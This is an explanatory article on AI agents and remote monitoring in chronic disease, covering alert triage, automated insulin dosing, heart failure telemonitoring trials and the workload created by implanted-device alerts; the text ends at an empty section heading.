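# AI agents that monitor chronic disease: alerts, dose changes and clinical judgement

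## What continuous monitoring does and where an AI agent enters

Remote patient monitoring collects health data from people at home, using scales, blood pressure cuffs, glucose sensors and other devices, so that a clinical team can act without waiting for a visit. Clinics use it mostly for chronic conditions such as diabetes, heart failure, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model* (Meda and Brennan-Davies, 2026) dates the first rapid growth of remote monitoring to the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital beds were scarce and staff tracked patients' oxygen levels from a distance.

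For a long time, the software that sent patients' readings to a clinic did little more than compare them with set limits. Companies and researchers are now adding AI agents. An AI agent is software that takes in a patient's data over time, decides what to do next, and sends alerts, gives advice or changes treatment with limited human direction. They hope to prevent avoidable admissions, which are hospital stays that earlier treatment would have made unnecessary. But someone has to read the agent's messages, and some drug doses may change without a clinician reviewing them first.

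### From a reading to a decision

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Sentinel, an AI agent built by the monitoring company AnsibleHealth. In one case, an 87-year-old woman weighed 72.05 kg on her home scale the day after she left hospital. She had a history of swollen limbs and took diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys shed water. The reading was meaningful only in comparison with her usual weight, which was between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. The paper reports that she gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which points to fluid rather than fat.

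Measurement is the easy step, but its frequency varies widely. A heart failure patient steps on a scale once a day. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor worn on the skin, estimates glucose every few minutes, which comes to 288 readings a day at five-minute intervals. Either the device sends the reading to a phone app, which forwards it to the clinic's platform, or the patient types it in. If the patient skips a weighing, software that only checks readings against limits will not raise an alert.

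The software then interprets the readings. In the simplest case, it checks whether a reading or trend has left the range the clinic set for the patient and, if so, sends a deviation alert. Some systems also issue a dose proposal, which is a specific suggested change of medication.

A person then has to respond, and many programmes fail at this step. Meda and Brennan-Davies found that staff often did not know who should review the readings, who should answer an alert and who should follow it up. They found little concern in the literature about the quality of the data. *Между приемами* ("Between appointments"), an article about such systems in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, argues that the clinic must decide in advance who checks each signal and by when, or the data become another queue of messages. Sentinel's labels set such deadlines: "emergency" means contact within 60 minutes, "urgent"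 means contact within 24 hours and "monitor" means a review within 14 days. For a weight gain like this woman's, the usual response would be a nurse's phone call and a change in the diuretic dose.

The team checks the patient's next few weights to see whether the diuretic worked, and adjusts treatment again if it did not. Clinicians call this titration, meaning stepwise adjustment towards a target. Insulin titration can go on for months, and with a CGM, clinicians can judge it by time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

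In the woman's case, the process would have failed at interpretation. A majority of the three clinicians who graded her reading for the study marked it "not an issue", while Sentinel marked it "urgent". Two physicians later re-graded the case, one as "urgent" and the other as "emergency". Both could see Sentinel's written reasoning as they graded, so their support is weaker evidence than a blind second opinion would be.

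### What older software did and what a language model adds

Rule-based software could already apply fixed limits, or limits that moved with the patient's recent average, and it could adjust insulin doses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared two insulin titration programs, iSage Rx and Sanofi's My Dose Coach, in March 2017, according to FDA records reproduced by Innolitics. Programs of this kind can work by a deterministic dosing rule, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs. For example, a hypothetical rule might add two units if the average of the last three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL, and subtract four if any reading is below 70.

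A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces text in reply. On its own it cannot look anything up in a live patient record. *From chat to act*, a review of such models in rheumatology, lists this limit alongside their tendency to invent medical facts. An agent gives the model tools to fetch data. Sentinel had 21 of them. For every reading, it pulled the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medications, past encounters and earlier vital signs. It then chose what else to open, such as records of phone calls or clinical notes, which threshold rules do not use. It made about ten tool calls per reading, and more for the cases it ended up labelling as emergencies.

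*VitalDiagnosis* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a conversation with the patient to monitoring that still relies partly on conventional thresholds. A small language model writes a short summary of the signal from a wearable, and a mix of thresholds and model inference flags events. A larger model then sends the patient a few questions about symptoms and likely causes, stopping once it has enough information. The system uses the answers to draft provisional advice. A clinician must explicitly review high-risk items but can confirm low-risk ones later. The system is a demonstration, with pilot studies under way and no patient results yet.

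A third addition is an explanation. Raphael Fraser, who co-wrote a review of AI-enabled wearables for diabetes, gives the example of an app that warns of rising glucose in the next 30 minutes but doesn't indicate whether a meal, stress or poor sleep is the cause. People who don't know the cause struggle to decide what to do, he says in the University at Buffalo's *Study Explores Value and Shortcomings of AI-Enhanced Wearable Devices* (2025). A language model can give a reason in plain words, though that reason may be wrong.

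In a rare direct comparison of old and new, Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel and two older, rule-based systems on the same 500 readings from 340 patients. They compared the results with the majority vote of three clinicians. The clinicians reached a majority on 467 readings and judged that 104 of these needed action within a day.

| System | Caught, of 104 | False alerts, of 363 | Share of alerts that were true |
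|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 102 | 148 | 41% |
| Limits adapted to each patient | 19 | 22 | 46% |
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 | 64% |

The adaptive rules failed because they learned to treat chronically abnormal values as normal. Sentinel produced about two thirds fewer false alerts than the fixed limits, but it missed twelve readings where they missed two. At least eleven of those twelve were urgent cases and not emergencies. That may well be a good tradeoff, but the paper says little about it in concluding that Sentinel "substantially outperformed" the thresholds. The paper is a company preprint based on historical data. The six clinicians whose votes set the reference standard are co-authors affiliated with AnsibleHealth, and all three graders of a reading agreed on only 43% of the sample.

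When Kim and colleagues gave Sentinel the same 100 readings five times, it returned the same label every time for 83 of them. That is respectable for sorting readings, since the clinicians matched their own earlier grades only about 76% of the time, but it would be alarming for insulin dosing. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* adds that language models still reason unreliably about numerical series over time, such as glucose traces. For this reason, UpDoc, an insulin app for type 2 diabetes, uses a language model for the conversation and a locked deterministic algorithm for the dose, as the law firm Steptoe describes it.

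Evidence from real patients remains limited. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* lists studies on heart and metabolic disease, including technical tests on simulated cases, an evaluation with five clinicians and five patients, and a randomised trial with 97 participants.

### Why anyone wants software to change a dose

Clinicians deliver most chronic care in visits months apart. Mills (2026), in *Doctor visits leave blind spots. AI is filling them in*, a Newsweek newsletter, observes that many of the decisions that shape a person's health happen between those visits, when people eat, sleep and take their medicines without a clinician watching. An alert can catch a crisis between visits, but it does nothing for the more common problem of a patient who stays moderately off target while the prescription goes unchanged.

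Therapeutic inertia is the failure to change treatment even though the patient is off target. *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a 2025 review of diabetes drugs, traces the definition to 2001 and notes that such inertia also occurs in heart failure and hypertension.

Paul, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Delay in treatment intensification increases the risks of cardiovascular events*, measured the delay in the records of 105,477 British patients with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. They used HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, with a usual target below 7%. In 30,471 patients, HbA1c stayed at or above 7% throughout the first year. Of these, 29% received neither a second oral drug nor insulin during follow-up, and the rest waited a median of 16 months for one or the other.

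The paper also reports that 40% of patients received the extra treatment within twelve months, but its counts show that this is 40% of those who ever received it. Of the 30,471 patients who were off target all year, 8,776 received it within twelve months, or about 29%, so the delay was worse than the 40% figure suggests.

Some of the delay was surely sensible. Patients over 70 were less likely to get more treatment, and for a frail person a looser target can be the right choice. A higher dose of the first drug did not count as a change in treatment. The data end in 2012, and some co-authors worked for Novo Nordisk, which sells insulin. Paul and colleagues also report 62% more heart attacks, strokes and heart failure among patients who were off target and waited over a year than among patients who had HbA1c below 7% and received early treatment. Patients with high HbA1c who got early treatment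 had 24% more events than that same comparison group, so delay cannot account for the whole difference, and an observational study cannot prove that it caused the rest.

Therapeutic inertia is well established, and it extends beyond glucose control. In *Treatment intensification and therapeutic inertia of antihypertensive therapy*, a cohort study of 6,956 Malaysian patients with diabetes and uncontrolled blood pressure, 38.6% got no additional drug even though a second reading was still too high.

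An AI agent can check a patient's readings every day and calculate the next step in treatment as soon as the readings justify one. This addresses delays that occur because nobody is checking, but not those with other causes. *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a systematic review, lists patients' reluctance and fear of side effects among the reasons for delay.

### Five levels of authority

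The amount of delay an agent can remove depends on how much it may do without a person's approval. The systems now in use or on trial fall into five levels of authority.

1. The agent only alerts. A person decides everything that follows. Sentinel, as Kim and colleagues tested it, belongs here.
2. The agent proposes a dose to a clinician, who accepts, alters or rejects it. DreaMed Advisor Pro works this way for people with type 1 diabetes who use an insulin pump and a CGM: according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for DreaMed Advisor Pro*, its recommendations go to physicians.
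3. The agent changes doses within a plan that a clinician has set beforehand. For UpDoc, as the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains, the clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm and the glucose targets. The software then gives the patient instructions inside those bounds.
4. The agent advises the patient directly, and no clinician approves each dose. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, reports the clearance of an app that sends insulin dose adjustments straight to people with type 2 diabetes who inject.
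5. The agent delivers the drug itself. In automated insulin delivery, software sets a pump's insulin from glucose sensor readings. The FDA cleared the first such system for type 2 diabetes, Insulet's SmartAdjust, after it reviewed a 13-week study of 289 adults.

A preset plan and direct advice differ only slightly, because no clinician approves the individual dose in either case. With a preset plan, though, a clinician has chosen the rule and the upper limit for that patient. With direct advice, the patient still gives the injection and can refuse to, but that last check is lost when a pump injects the dose.

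Authority also has little to do with how advanced the software is. Sentinel runs on a large language model but may only send alerts, whereas titration programs in 2017 could already calculate a patient's next insulin dose. Low authority does not guarantee low risk either. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents by how severe and direct the harm from an error would be, and puts software that influences triage in its second-highest tier even when a clinician signs off. An alert-only agent that fails to flag a patient's heart failure can do great harm, because a clinic that relies on it may have no other reason to check on the patient.

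### The arithmetic of alerts

Alerting looks like the cautious choice. Its cost appears only when one counts, and the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a clinic monitors 1,000 patients, and each day two of them truly deteriorate. The software makes one judgement per patient per day. Its sensitivity, the share of true deteriorations that it catches, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of stable patients that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. It then catches 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 deteriorations a day. It also raises a false alert for 5% of the 998 stable patients, which makes about 50. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is

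1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 49.9) ≈ 3%.

If each alert takes five minutes, a nurse spends more than four hours a day handling alerts, nearly all of it on patients who are fine. The clinic's alert burden is the number of alerts and the hours spent on them.

| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| False alerts a day | about 50 | about 10 |
| Positive predictive value | about 3% | about 14% |
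| Time at five minutes each | about 4 h 20 min | just under 1 h |

Even if the software caught every deterioration, the share of true alerts would rise only from 3% to about 4%. That share depends almost entirely on specificity, because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by about 500 to one. Extra sensors add more false alerts. Three independent checks per patient, each with 95% specificity, would together flag about 14% of stable patients, or about 140 people a day.

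The same reasoning applies to Sentinel's positive predictive value of 64%. The patients in that test had a mean age of 70 and a median of 19 recorded conditions, and clinicians judged that 22% of the readings needed action. If Sentinel had the same sensitivity and specificity in the imaginary clinic, about 1% of its alerts would be true. Its specificity might well be higher among healthier people, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that a positive predictive value measured in one population can't be assumed to hold in another.

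Meda and Brennan-Davies propose that software should handle most of the variation without alerting anyone, that nurses should handle what passes a preset threshold, and that physicians should see only the cases that need a diagnosis, a change of treatment or difficult judgement. Given the numbers above, the success of this scheme depends on the software's specificity. The actual number of alerts, which researchers have counted for implanted heart devices, also depends on how clinics set their limits.

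Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. A nurse who has opened forty-nine false alerts, for example, may be slow to open the fiftieth. Automation bias is the opposite error, accepting a machine's output despite having evidence that should have led one to reject it. A clinician makes this error by approving a proposed dose for a patient who has just said that she has stopped eating. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. It can affect patients who used to work out their own insulin doses as well as the clinicians who taught them.

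## Heart failure telemonitoring and avoidable admissions

In heart failure, the heart no longer pumps or fills well enough to meet the body's needs. Up to a quarter of American patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge, according to Victoria‐Castro, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic randomized trial assessing the impact of digital health technology*. Many of these stays follow a build-up of fluid that a higher diuretic dose might have cleared at home. Monitoring should therefore have its best chance of preventing admissions in heart failure, and researchers have been testing whether it does in large randomised trials since 2006.

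In those trials, people read the data and decided what to do. The results still matter for AI agents, because an agent would work from much the same signals and its alerts would need the same response.

### How fluid builds up and what reveals it

A weakened heart pumps less blood, and the kidneys respond to the lower flow by retaining salt and water. The extra fluid raises the pressure in the veins that feed the heart and in the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs. The patient may feel no different for a while. Then fluid seeps into the lungs and legs. The patient gains weight, their ankles swell, and they become breathless, first on the stairs and later when lying flat. By that stage diuretic tablets may no longer be enough, and hospital staff give the drug into a vein.

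Weight is the cheapest signal to measure, and clinics usually look for a gain over a day or a week. Two of the three digital tools that Victoria‐Castro and colleagues chose for a trial at Yale flagged a gain of 3 lb (1.4 kg) in 24 hours or 5 lb (2.3 kg) in seven days. The woman in the Sentinel case would have triggered either alert, but many patients would not, because fluid can move from the veins of the abdomen into the lungs without adding weight, and a patient who eats little can lose fat and muscle while retaining water. Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, cite research with implanted sensors showing that weight is a poor guide to the pressure inside the heart.

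Sensors that detect earlier changes give more warning. Some pacemakers and defibrillators already record heart sounds, heart rate, activity and the electrical resistance of the chest, which falls as fluid collects. *Noninvasive Hemodynamic Assessment by a Sensor Patch* reports that algorithms combining these readings can show a raised risk up to a month before the patient falls ill. For a patch worn on the skin, it gives a median warning of 6.5 days, which is not quite comparable with the one-month maximum.

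A single sensor tends to detect heart failure events poorly. *Artificial intelligence and digital health for volume maintenance in hemodialysis patients* reports that measuring chest resistance alone detected 21.6% of events in one trial of implanted devices, while an index of several signals detected 70% in another. Wearable vests that measure chest resistance have done better, though in small studies. *The Role of Wearables in Heart Failure* describes one vest with 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity in 91 patients, and another with 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity in 106 patients, which detected a larger share of events but raised far more false alarms.

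### Two large American trials with no benefit

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the Tele-HF trial, which enrolled 1,653 people at 33 cardiology practices who had all been in hospital for heart failure within the previous 30 days. Half, chosen at random, were to phone an automated line every day and use the keypad to answer questions about their symptoms and weight. Certain answers raised a flag, and the practice then had to contact the patient and record what it did.

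In the trial by Chaudhry and colleagues, 52.3% of monitored patients had died or returned to hospital after 180 days, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care. Readmission rates for heart failure were also similar, at 27.5% and 27.0%. Conditions were highly favourable to telemonitoring: the researchers chose practices that were keen to take part, paid them, had the vendor train their staff, and gave patients scales and telephones if they needed them. A review of earlier, mostly smaller studies had linked telemonitoring to 44% fewer deaths and 21% fewer heart failure admissions, so the trial is also a reason to be cautious about promising early results.

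Ong and colleagues designed their trial, BEAT-HF, to fix what they saw as weaknesses in Tele-HF. They recruited 1,437 patients with a median age of 73 at six academic hospitals in California. A nurse taught each monitored patient about heart failure before discharge. At home, electronic devices automatically sent the patient's weight, blood pressure, heart rate and answers to three questions about symptoms. Nurses in a call centre checked the data daily and gave each patient up to nine scheduled coaching calls over six months.

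In the trial by Ong and colleagues, home monitoring did not reduce readmissions, which were 50.8% with monitoring and 49.2% without. They did not report heart failure readmissions separately. By six months, 14.0% of monitored patients and 15.8% of the others had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer monitored patients died in the first 30 days (3.4% against 5.4%), but Ong and colleagues traced this to deaths in hospital after randomisation, so home monitoring is unlikely to have caused it. Among patients who answered the six-month survey, those who were monitored reported a somewhat better quality of life.

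### A German trial with doctors on duty day and night

*Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) reports a more ambitious trial of 1,571 patients who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression. Each day the monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, oxygen level and a rating of their own health to a centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Software ranked them by risk, using these data and a blood test repeated every three months. Doctors were available at all hours and could change a patient's drugs, arrange a visit from a local doctor or send the patient to hospital.

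Koehler and colleagues counted days lost, meaning days that a patient spent in hospital for an unplanned cardiovascular reason or lost by dying before the end of follow-up. They chose this measure because monitoring might cause more admissions but shorter ones. Monitored patients lost 17.8 days a year and the others 24.2. The paper gives a ratio of 0.80 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.00, so the result was only just statistically significant. (Simple division of the two averages gives 0.74.)

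Most of the days saved, about four per patient per year, came from fewer deaths, with 61 in the monitored group and 89 with usual care. About two more came from shorter unplanned cardiovascular stays, which took up 1.71% of the monitored patients' time and 2.29% of the others' time, a difference that chance could explain. Days in hospital for heart failure alone were also lower with monitoring, at 3.8 a year against 5.6, and this result was statistically stronger. TIM-HF2 is therefore decent evidence that a staffed service can shorten the time people spend in hospital with heart failure, but weaker evidence that it prevents admissions in general.

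The finding on deaths is less secure than it looks. The analysis left out 31 patients from the monitored group, most of whom never started monitoring, but only two from the usual-care group. When Koehler and colleagues counted deaths up to day 393 for everyone in the analysis, including people who had withdrawn, the ratio was 0.74 (interval 0.54 to 1.02), which just misses statistical significance. Neither quality of life nor NT-proBNP, a standard blood marker of strain on the heart, differed between the groups. A 30% lower death rate would be a very large effect for a service of this kind, and the finding needs to be tested in a second trial.

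Unusually, Koehler and colleagues checked the reported admissions against health insurers' records, and they found 262 that the investigators had missed. Of these, 248 were in the usual-care group, whose doctors saw them only every three months. Without the check, monitoring would have looked much worse than it was. Tele-HF relied on medical records and on asking patients and their doctors, so it may have had some of the same bias. BEAT-HF used California's statewide discharge data and still found no benefit.

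### Pressure sensors in the pulmonary artery

If weight is a poor signal, measuring pressure in the pulmonary artery ought to help. A doctor threads a small sensor through a vein into the artery, and the patient takes readings at home. Koehler and colleagues note that the first large trial, CHAMPION, found significantly fewer heart failure readmissions when doctors adjusted treatment to these readings. MONITOR-HF, a later Dutch trial, also reported fewer heart failure admissions, although its patients knew which group they were in.

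Lindenfeld, Zile and colleagues (2021), in *Haemodynamic-Guided Management of Heart Failure (GUIDE-HF)*, tested whether the benefit extended to people with milder or more severe symptoms, and to some who had not been in hospital recently. They implanted the sensor in 1,000 patients at 118 centres in the United States and Canada, but gave doctors the readings for only half of them. Patients did not know which half they were in. The comparison is cleaner than in most monitoring trials because both groups had the device.

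Over a year there were 253 deaths, heart failure admissions and urgent hospital visits in the guided group and 289 in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Heart failure events alone were 15% lower in the guided group, which was also not significant. Lindenfeld and colleagues had planned a separate analysis of the period before COVID-19, when heart failure events were 24% lower with guided treatment. Once the pandemic began, the difference disappeared because the control group's event rate fell by 21% while the guided group's barely changed.

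GUIDE-HF's pre-pandemic result may be the more accurate one. But if people had been avoiding hospitals during the pandemic, both groups should have had fewer events, so the pandemic does not obviously explain why the result changed. Abbott, which makes the pressure sensor, paid for the trial. The sensor probably reduces heart failure admissions in the kind of patients enrolled in CHAMPION, but after GUIDE-HF it remains uncertain whether it does so in other heart failure patients.

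The table gives the monitored or guided group first.

| Trial | Heart failure admissions | Admissions for any reason | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF, 180 days | 27.5% and 27.0% of patients | 49.3% and 47.4% | 11.1% and 11.4% |
| BEAT-HF, 180 days | Not reported separately | 50.8% and 49.2% | 14.0% and 15.8% |
| TIM-HF2, about one year | 3.8 and 5.6 days in hospital per year | Fewer in total | 7.9 and 11.3 per 100 person-years |
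| GUIDE-HF, one year | 15% fewer events, including urgent visits; not significant | Not an outcome in the main analysis | Counted within the combined outcome |

### Why the results differ

Patient selection explains only part of the difference. Koehler and colleagues based their enrolment criteria on their earlier trial, TIM-HF, in which people with a recent admission and no major depression had seemed to benefit. Everyone in the two American trials had also recently been in hospital, and only about 11% of BEAT-HF's patients had recorded depression, too few for their inclusion to have masked a sizeable benefit among the rest.

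The American patients were at greater risk, however. In Tele-HF about 11% of the usual-care group died within six months, while in TIM-HF2 a similar share died within a year. People who have just left hospital return for many reasons besides fluid retention. Monitoring may suit patients who have had a few weeks to settle. In TIM-HF2 the average patient joined three months after discharge.

Adherence differed far more between the trials. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitored group never made a call, and among those who did, the share calling at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% by the last. In BEAT-HF, only 55% of patients sent data on more than half of their first 30 days. In TIM-HF2, 97% sent data on at least 70% of days. Poor adherence surely hurt the results of the American trials.

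Adherence alone can't explain the trial results, though. Ong and colleagues point out that TIM-HF had high adherence and better technology than Tele-HF but still showed no significant benefit. Adherence also depends partly on staffing. The Berlin centre, for example, contacted patients within 24 hours of a missed transmission.

Signal quality explains less of the difference between trial results than one might expect. BEAT-HF and TIM-HF2 both used weight, blood pressure, heart rate and patients' own reports. TIM-HF2 added heart rhythm, oxygen levels and a blood test, but these are much weaker signals than pressure measured by a sensor in the pulmonary artery. GUIDE-HF used such a sensor and did not produce a clear result.

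The trials also differed in what happened after a worrying reading. In Tele-HF, staff looked at the data only on weekdays, so a flag raised on Friday evening could wait until Monday. Cardiologists adjusted drugs in response, but nobody systematically recorded how often or how quickly. In BEAT-HF, a call-centre nurse phoned the patient to find out what was wrong. If the symptoms were concerning, the nurse told the patient to contact their own doctor, notified that doctor and, where necessary, sent the patient to an emergency department. Ong and colleagues list the lack of direct integration with the practices treating the patients as a limitation of the trial.

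In TIM-HF2, the doctor who saw the reading could change the prescription the same day. The centre made 3,546 drug changes in 765 patients, a median of three each. Koehler and colleagues believe that a substantial part of the benefit came from raising the doses of recommended heart failure drugs and promptly adjusting diuretic doses. If they are right, TIM-HF2 worked partly as a titration service, correcting therapeutic inertia as much as catching emergencies. That would also fit the results, since better long-term drug treatment can lower deaths without a matching fall in admissions. Readers cannot check this explanation from the published comparison because the paper does not report how often usual-care patients had their drugs changed.

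Other evidence supports this. Before Tele-HF, the same research group had cut readmissions by 44 percentage points in a small trial at one hospital, where a skilled nurse managed the patients herself. Tele-HF was meant to test whether an automated system could work without her calls. The Veterans Health Administration's telehealth programme also put nurses in charge, with written protocols and doctors available as backup. Meda and Brennan-Davies cite about 41% fewer admissions and 70% fewer inpatient days in that programme, although these figures do not come from a randomised trial. In a randomised trial described in *Noninvasive Hemodynamic Assessment by a Sensor Patch*, patients whose treatment was guided by an acoustic heart test had a 40% lower hazard of heart failure admission or death. Clinicians did the test during a visit, so they could act on the result immediately.

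The response pathway (who sees a reading, how soon, and with what authority to change treatment) appears to affect the result more than the sensor does. This is an inference from comparing trials that also differed in country, patients and education. In TIM-HF, the same group also managed patients remotely but saw no overall benefit, so a good response probably helps only patients whom treatment can still keep out of hospital. A direct test would give two groups the same scale and vary only who may change the diuretic and how fast.

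A fast response also requires many staff. The Berlin centre had four doctors and five nurses working full time during the day, plus two doctors on call every night. It followed 765 trial patients for about a year each over nearly five years, so if it served only trial patients, it had roughly 160 at any one time. Staff carried out 38,694 case reviews, about eleven for every drug change. An AI agent could plausibly take over much of that reviewing. But if the agent is allowed only to send alerts, as Sentinel is, patients would still have to wait for a doctor to change their drugs.

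Some programmes deliberately let clinicians decide whether to respond to a warning. In the Yale trial, Victoria‐Castro and colleagues asked clinicians to phone patients after a warning but did not require it, because they worried about alert fatigue. This is considerate to staff, but the phone call is the decisive step, and it then depends on whether someone has time to make it.

### What machine learning has added

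So far, machine learning has mainly produced earlier and somewhat better warnings. The best-known example is LINK-HF, an observational study of 100 patients who wore a disposable chest patch. The patch recorded the heart's electrical signal, heart rate, breathing, posture and activity. An algorithm learned each patient's usual pattern in the 72 hours after discharge, compared later readings with what that pattern predicted, and combined the differences into one score. A high enough score counted as a warning.

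*Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases*, a 2025 review, reports that an algorithm predicted heart failure admissions with a sensitivity of 76% to 88%, a specificity of 85% and a median warning of 6.5 days, which is plenty of time to adjust a diuretic. But 98% of the patients were men, the analysis omitted five events because of compliance problems, and the researchers had no separate group of patients on which to test the algorithm. The analysis was also retrospective, as *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* notes, so it could not show whether a warning would have kept anyone out of hospital.

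The 85% specificity is also a problem. If it held for daily judgements, there would be three times as many false alerts as in the imaginary clinic with 95% specificity. The baseline could also be wrong if it is taken just after discharge, because the algorithm would treat any extra fluid the patient still carried as normal. The adaptive limits that failed beside Sentinel had a similar flaw.

LINK-HF2, the successor study, began with 27 veterans whose experience helped the researchers make the system easier for patients and clinicians to use. The same 2025 review describes the study as recently completed. Its value will depend on whether clinicians who received the warnings had fewer patients admitted, which a better accuracy figure would not show.

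Two other projects come closer to that question. *From Wristbands to Implants* reports a 38% relative reduction in heart failure readmissions with a patch made by Zoll that tracks fluid in the chest, or about one readmission prevented for every 14 patients. Patients were not randomised, so some of the difference may have come from who was monitored or when. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* describes a predictive model that gave clinicians each patient's risk factors and targeted recommendations chosen from a set of 26. Readmissions fell in the six months after the model was introduced, but that study was not randomised either. Hospitals often introduce such tools when readmissions are unusually high or when they are making other improvements, and rates may fall for those reasons alone.

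None of this evidence shows that an AI agent reduces admissions for heart failure. The randomised trials tested monitoring in which people responded to the data, sometimes with software to sort it, and the machine-learning studies mostly tested prediction. A convincing trial would randomly assign patients to a clinical team with an agent or to the same team without one, and count every admission using insurers' or state records. ADVOCATE, a programme to build a heart failure agent and a second agent to supervise it, will need such a trial to show that it reduces admissions.

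### COPD

The evidence is even thinner for COPD. In *How artificial intelligence could improve the diagnosis and management*, written for GOLD, the international body that publishes the main COPD guidance, Agusti, Vila and colleagues (2026) find limited evidence that remote monitoring, with or without AI, changes outcomes that matter to patients. Meda and Brennan-Davies are more hopeful and cite broad reviews suggesting that monitoring may reduce admissions for COPD and cardiovascular disease. Neither paper is a systematic review. GOLD's position is safer to plan around, because pooled early studies in heart failure were similarly encouraging before the Tele-HF trial found no benefit.

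Early warning of a COPD flare-up can help because clinicians can respond with steroids, antibiotics or a stronger inhaler. Agusti and colleagues suggest that AI might help by spotting flare-ups sooner or checking whether patients use their inhalers properly.

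## Heart-rhythm alerts and the work they create

Cardiology clinics have monitored implanted heart devices remotely for years, so they have the best counts of how many alerts continuous monitoring produces. Pacemakers correct a slow heartbeat, and defibrillators shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. A loop recorder, also called an insertable cardiac monitor, only records the heart's rhythm, for up to three years. It is about a third the size of an AAA battery, and a doctor places it under the skin, often after an unexplained faint or stroke.

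Many of the alerts concern atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that can lead to clots that cause a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk, so the first true alert can matter a great deal, but the fiftieth usually matters much less.

### What implanted devices send

In *Data deluge from remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Bawa, Kabra and colleagues (2023) counted 384,796 transmissions from 32,721 patients at 67 American clinics over about two years. Technicians at Octagos Health, a company that reviews device data for clinics, looked at each transmission first. They dismissed 57% as repetitive, redundant or the result of electrical noise, and forwarded 30% as routine scheduled reports and 13% as alerts.

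The technicians also graded alerts by urgency, including many they then dismissed. About 11% were classed as urgent, a category that covers events such as newly discovered atrial fibrillation or a shock from a defibrillator. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Device | Patients | Transmissions | All graded alerts | Urgent alerts | Transmissions per device per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
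| Loop recorders | 26% | 40% | 52% | 29% | 9.1 |
| Defibrillators | 27% | 30% | 28% | 56% | 6.6 |
| Pacemakers | 47% | 30% | 20% | 14% | 3.7 |

A quarter of the patients had loop recorders, which produced half of all alerts. Similarly, in an earlier count of 26,713 patients, quoted in Implicity's *Editorial Alert Based Remote Monitoring for CIED Patients*, 19% had loop recorders, which sent 50% of the alerts.

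The number of alerts per patient varies far more between studies. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* reports 3.0 transmissions per patient per month, or 36 a year, from one model of loop recorder at 23 European centres. That is about four times the American figure. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* cites a database in which 11,624 patients with pacemakers or defibrillators generated about three million alerts, roughly 260 each. Much of this variation probably comes from device settings and from what each study counts as an alert, so a clinic would do better to plan its staffing from its own alert count.

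A few patients can produce most of the work. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), 7% of 445 people with loop recorders at four Scottish hospitals generated more than 90% of the alerts. Every month, staff at the US Veterans Health Administration identify patients whose devices have transmitted more than seven times in 30 days, according to *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program*. In about half of these cases, the device sent the alerts automatically, and staff adjust its settings as needed. In the other half, the patient pressed the button, and the local clinic calls to find out what is worrying them.

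### Why loop recorders produce more than their share

A loop recorder is meant to find an undiagnosed rhythm problem, so clinics accept a sensitive detector that raises many false alarms, as Bawa and colleagues explain. Its signal is also poorer than that of a pacemaker or defibrillator, which usually has wires inside the heart. A loop recorder picks up the heartbeat through tissue and is more prone to noise from movement, as Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. Extra beats can look like atrial fibrillation, and a brief loss of signal can look like a pause in the heartbeat. Scheduling also adds some routine reports, because the clinics in the American count collected them every 31 days from loop recorders and every 91 days from most other devices.

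Alarms also repeat, because a loop recorder keeps raising them after the clinic has made the diagnosis. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* describes 172 stroke patients whose recorders raised 17,742 alarms for atrial fibrillation over a median of about three and a half years. Only 48 of these were correct alarms that led to a diagnosis, and another 1,121 were false alarms in patients with no diagnosis. So about 4% of the alarms that could have revealed something new did so, close to the 3% in the imaginary clinic described earlier.

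The remaining 16,573 alarms, 93% of the total, came after doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The doctors used them to judge how much of the time a patient was in the abnormal rhythm and whether to change treatment. But a monthly summary could probably have served that purpose with far less reading.

### How long each alert takes

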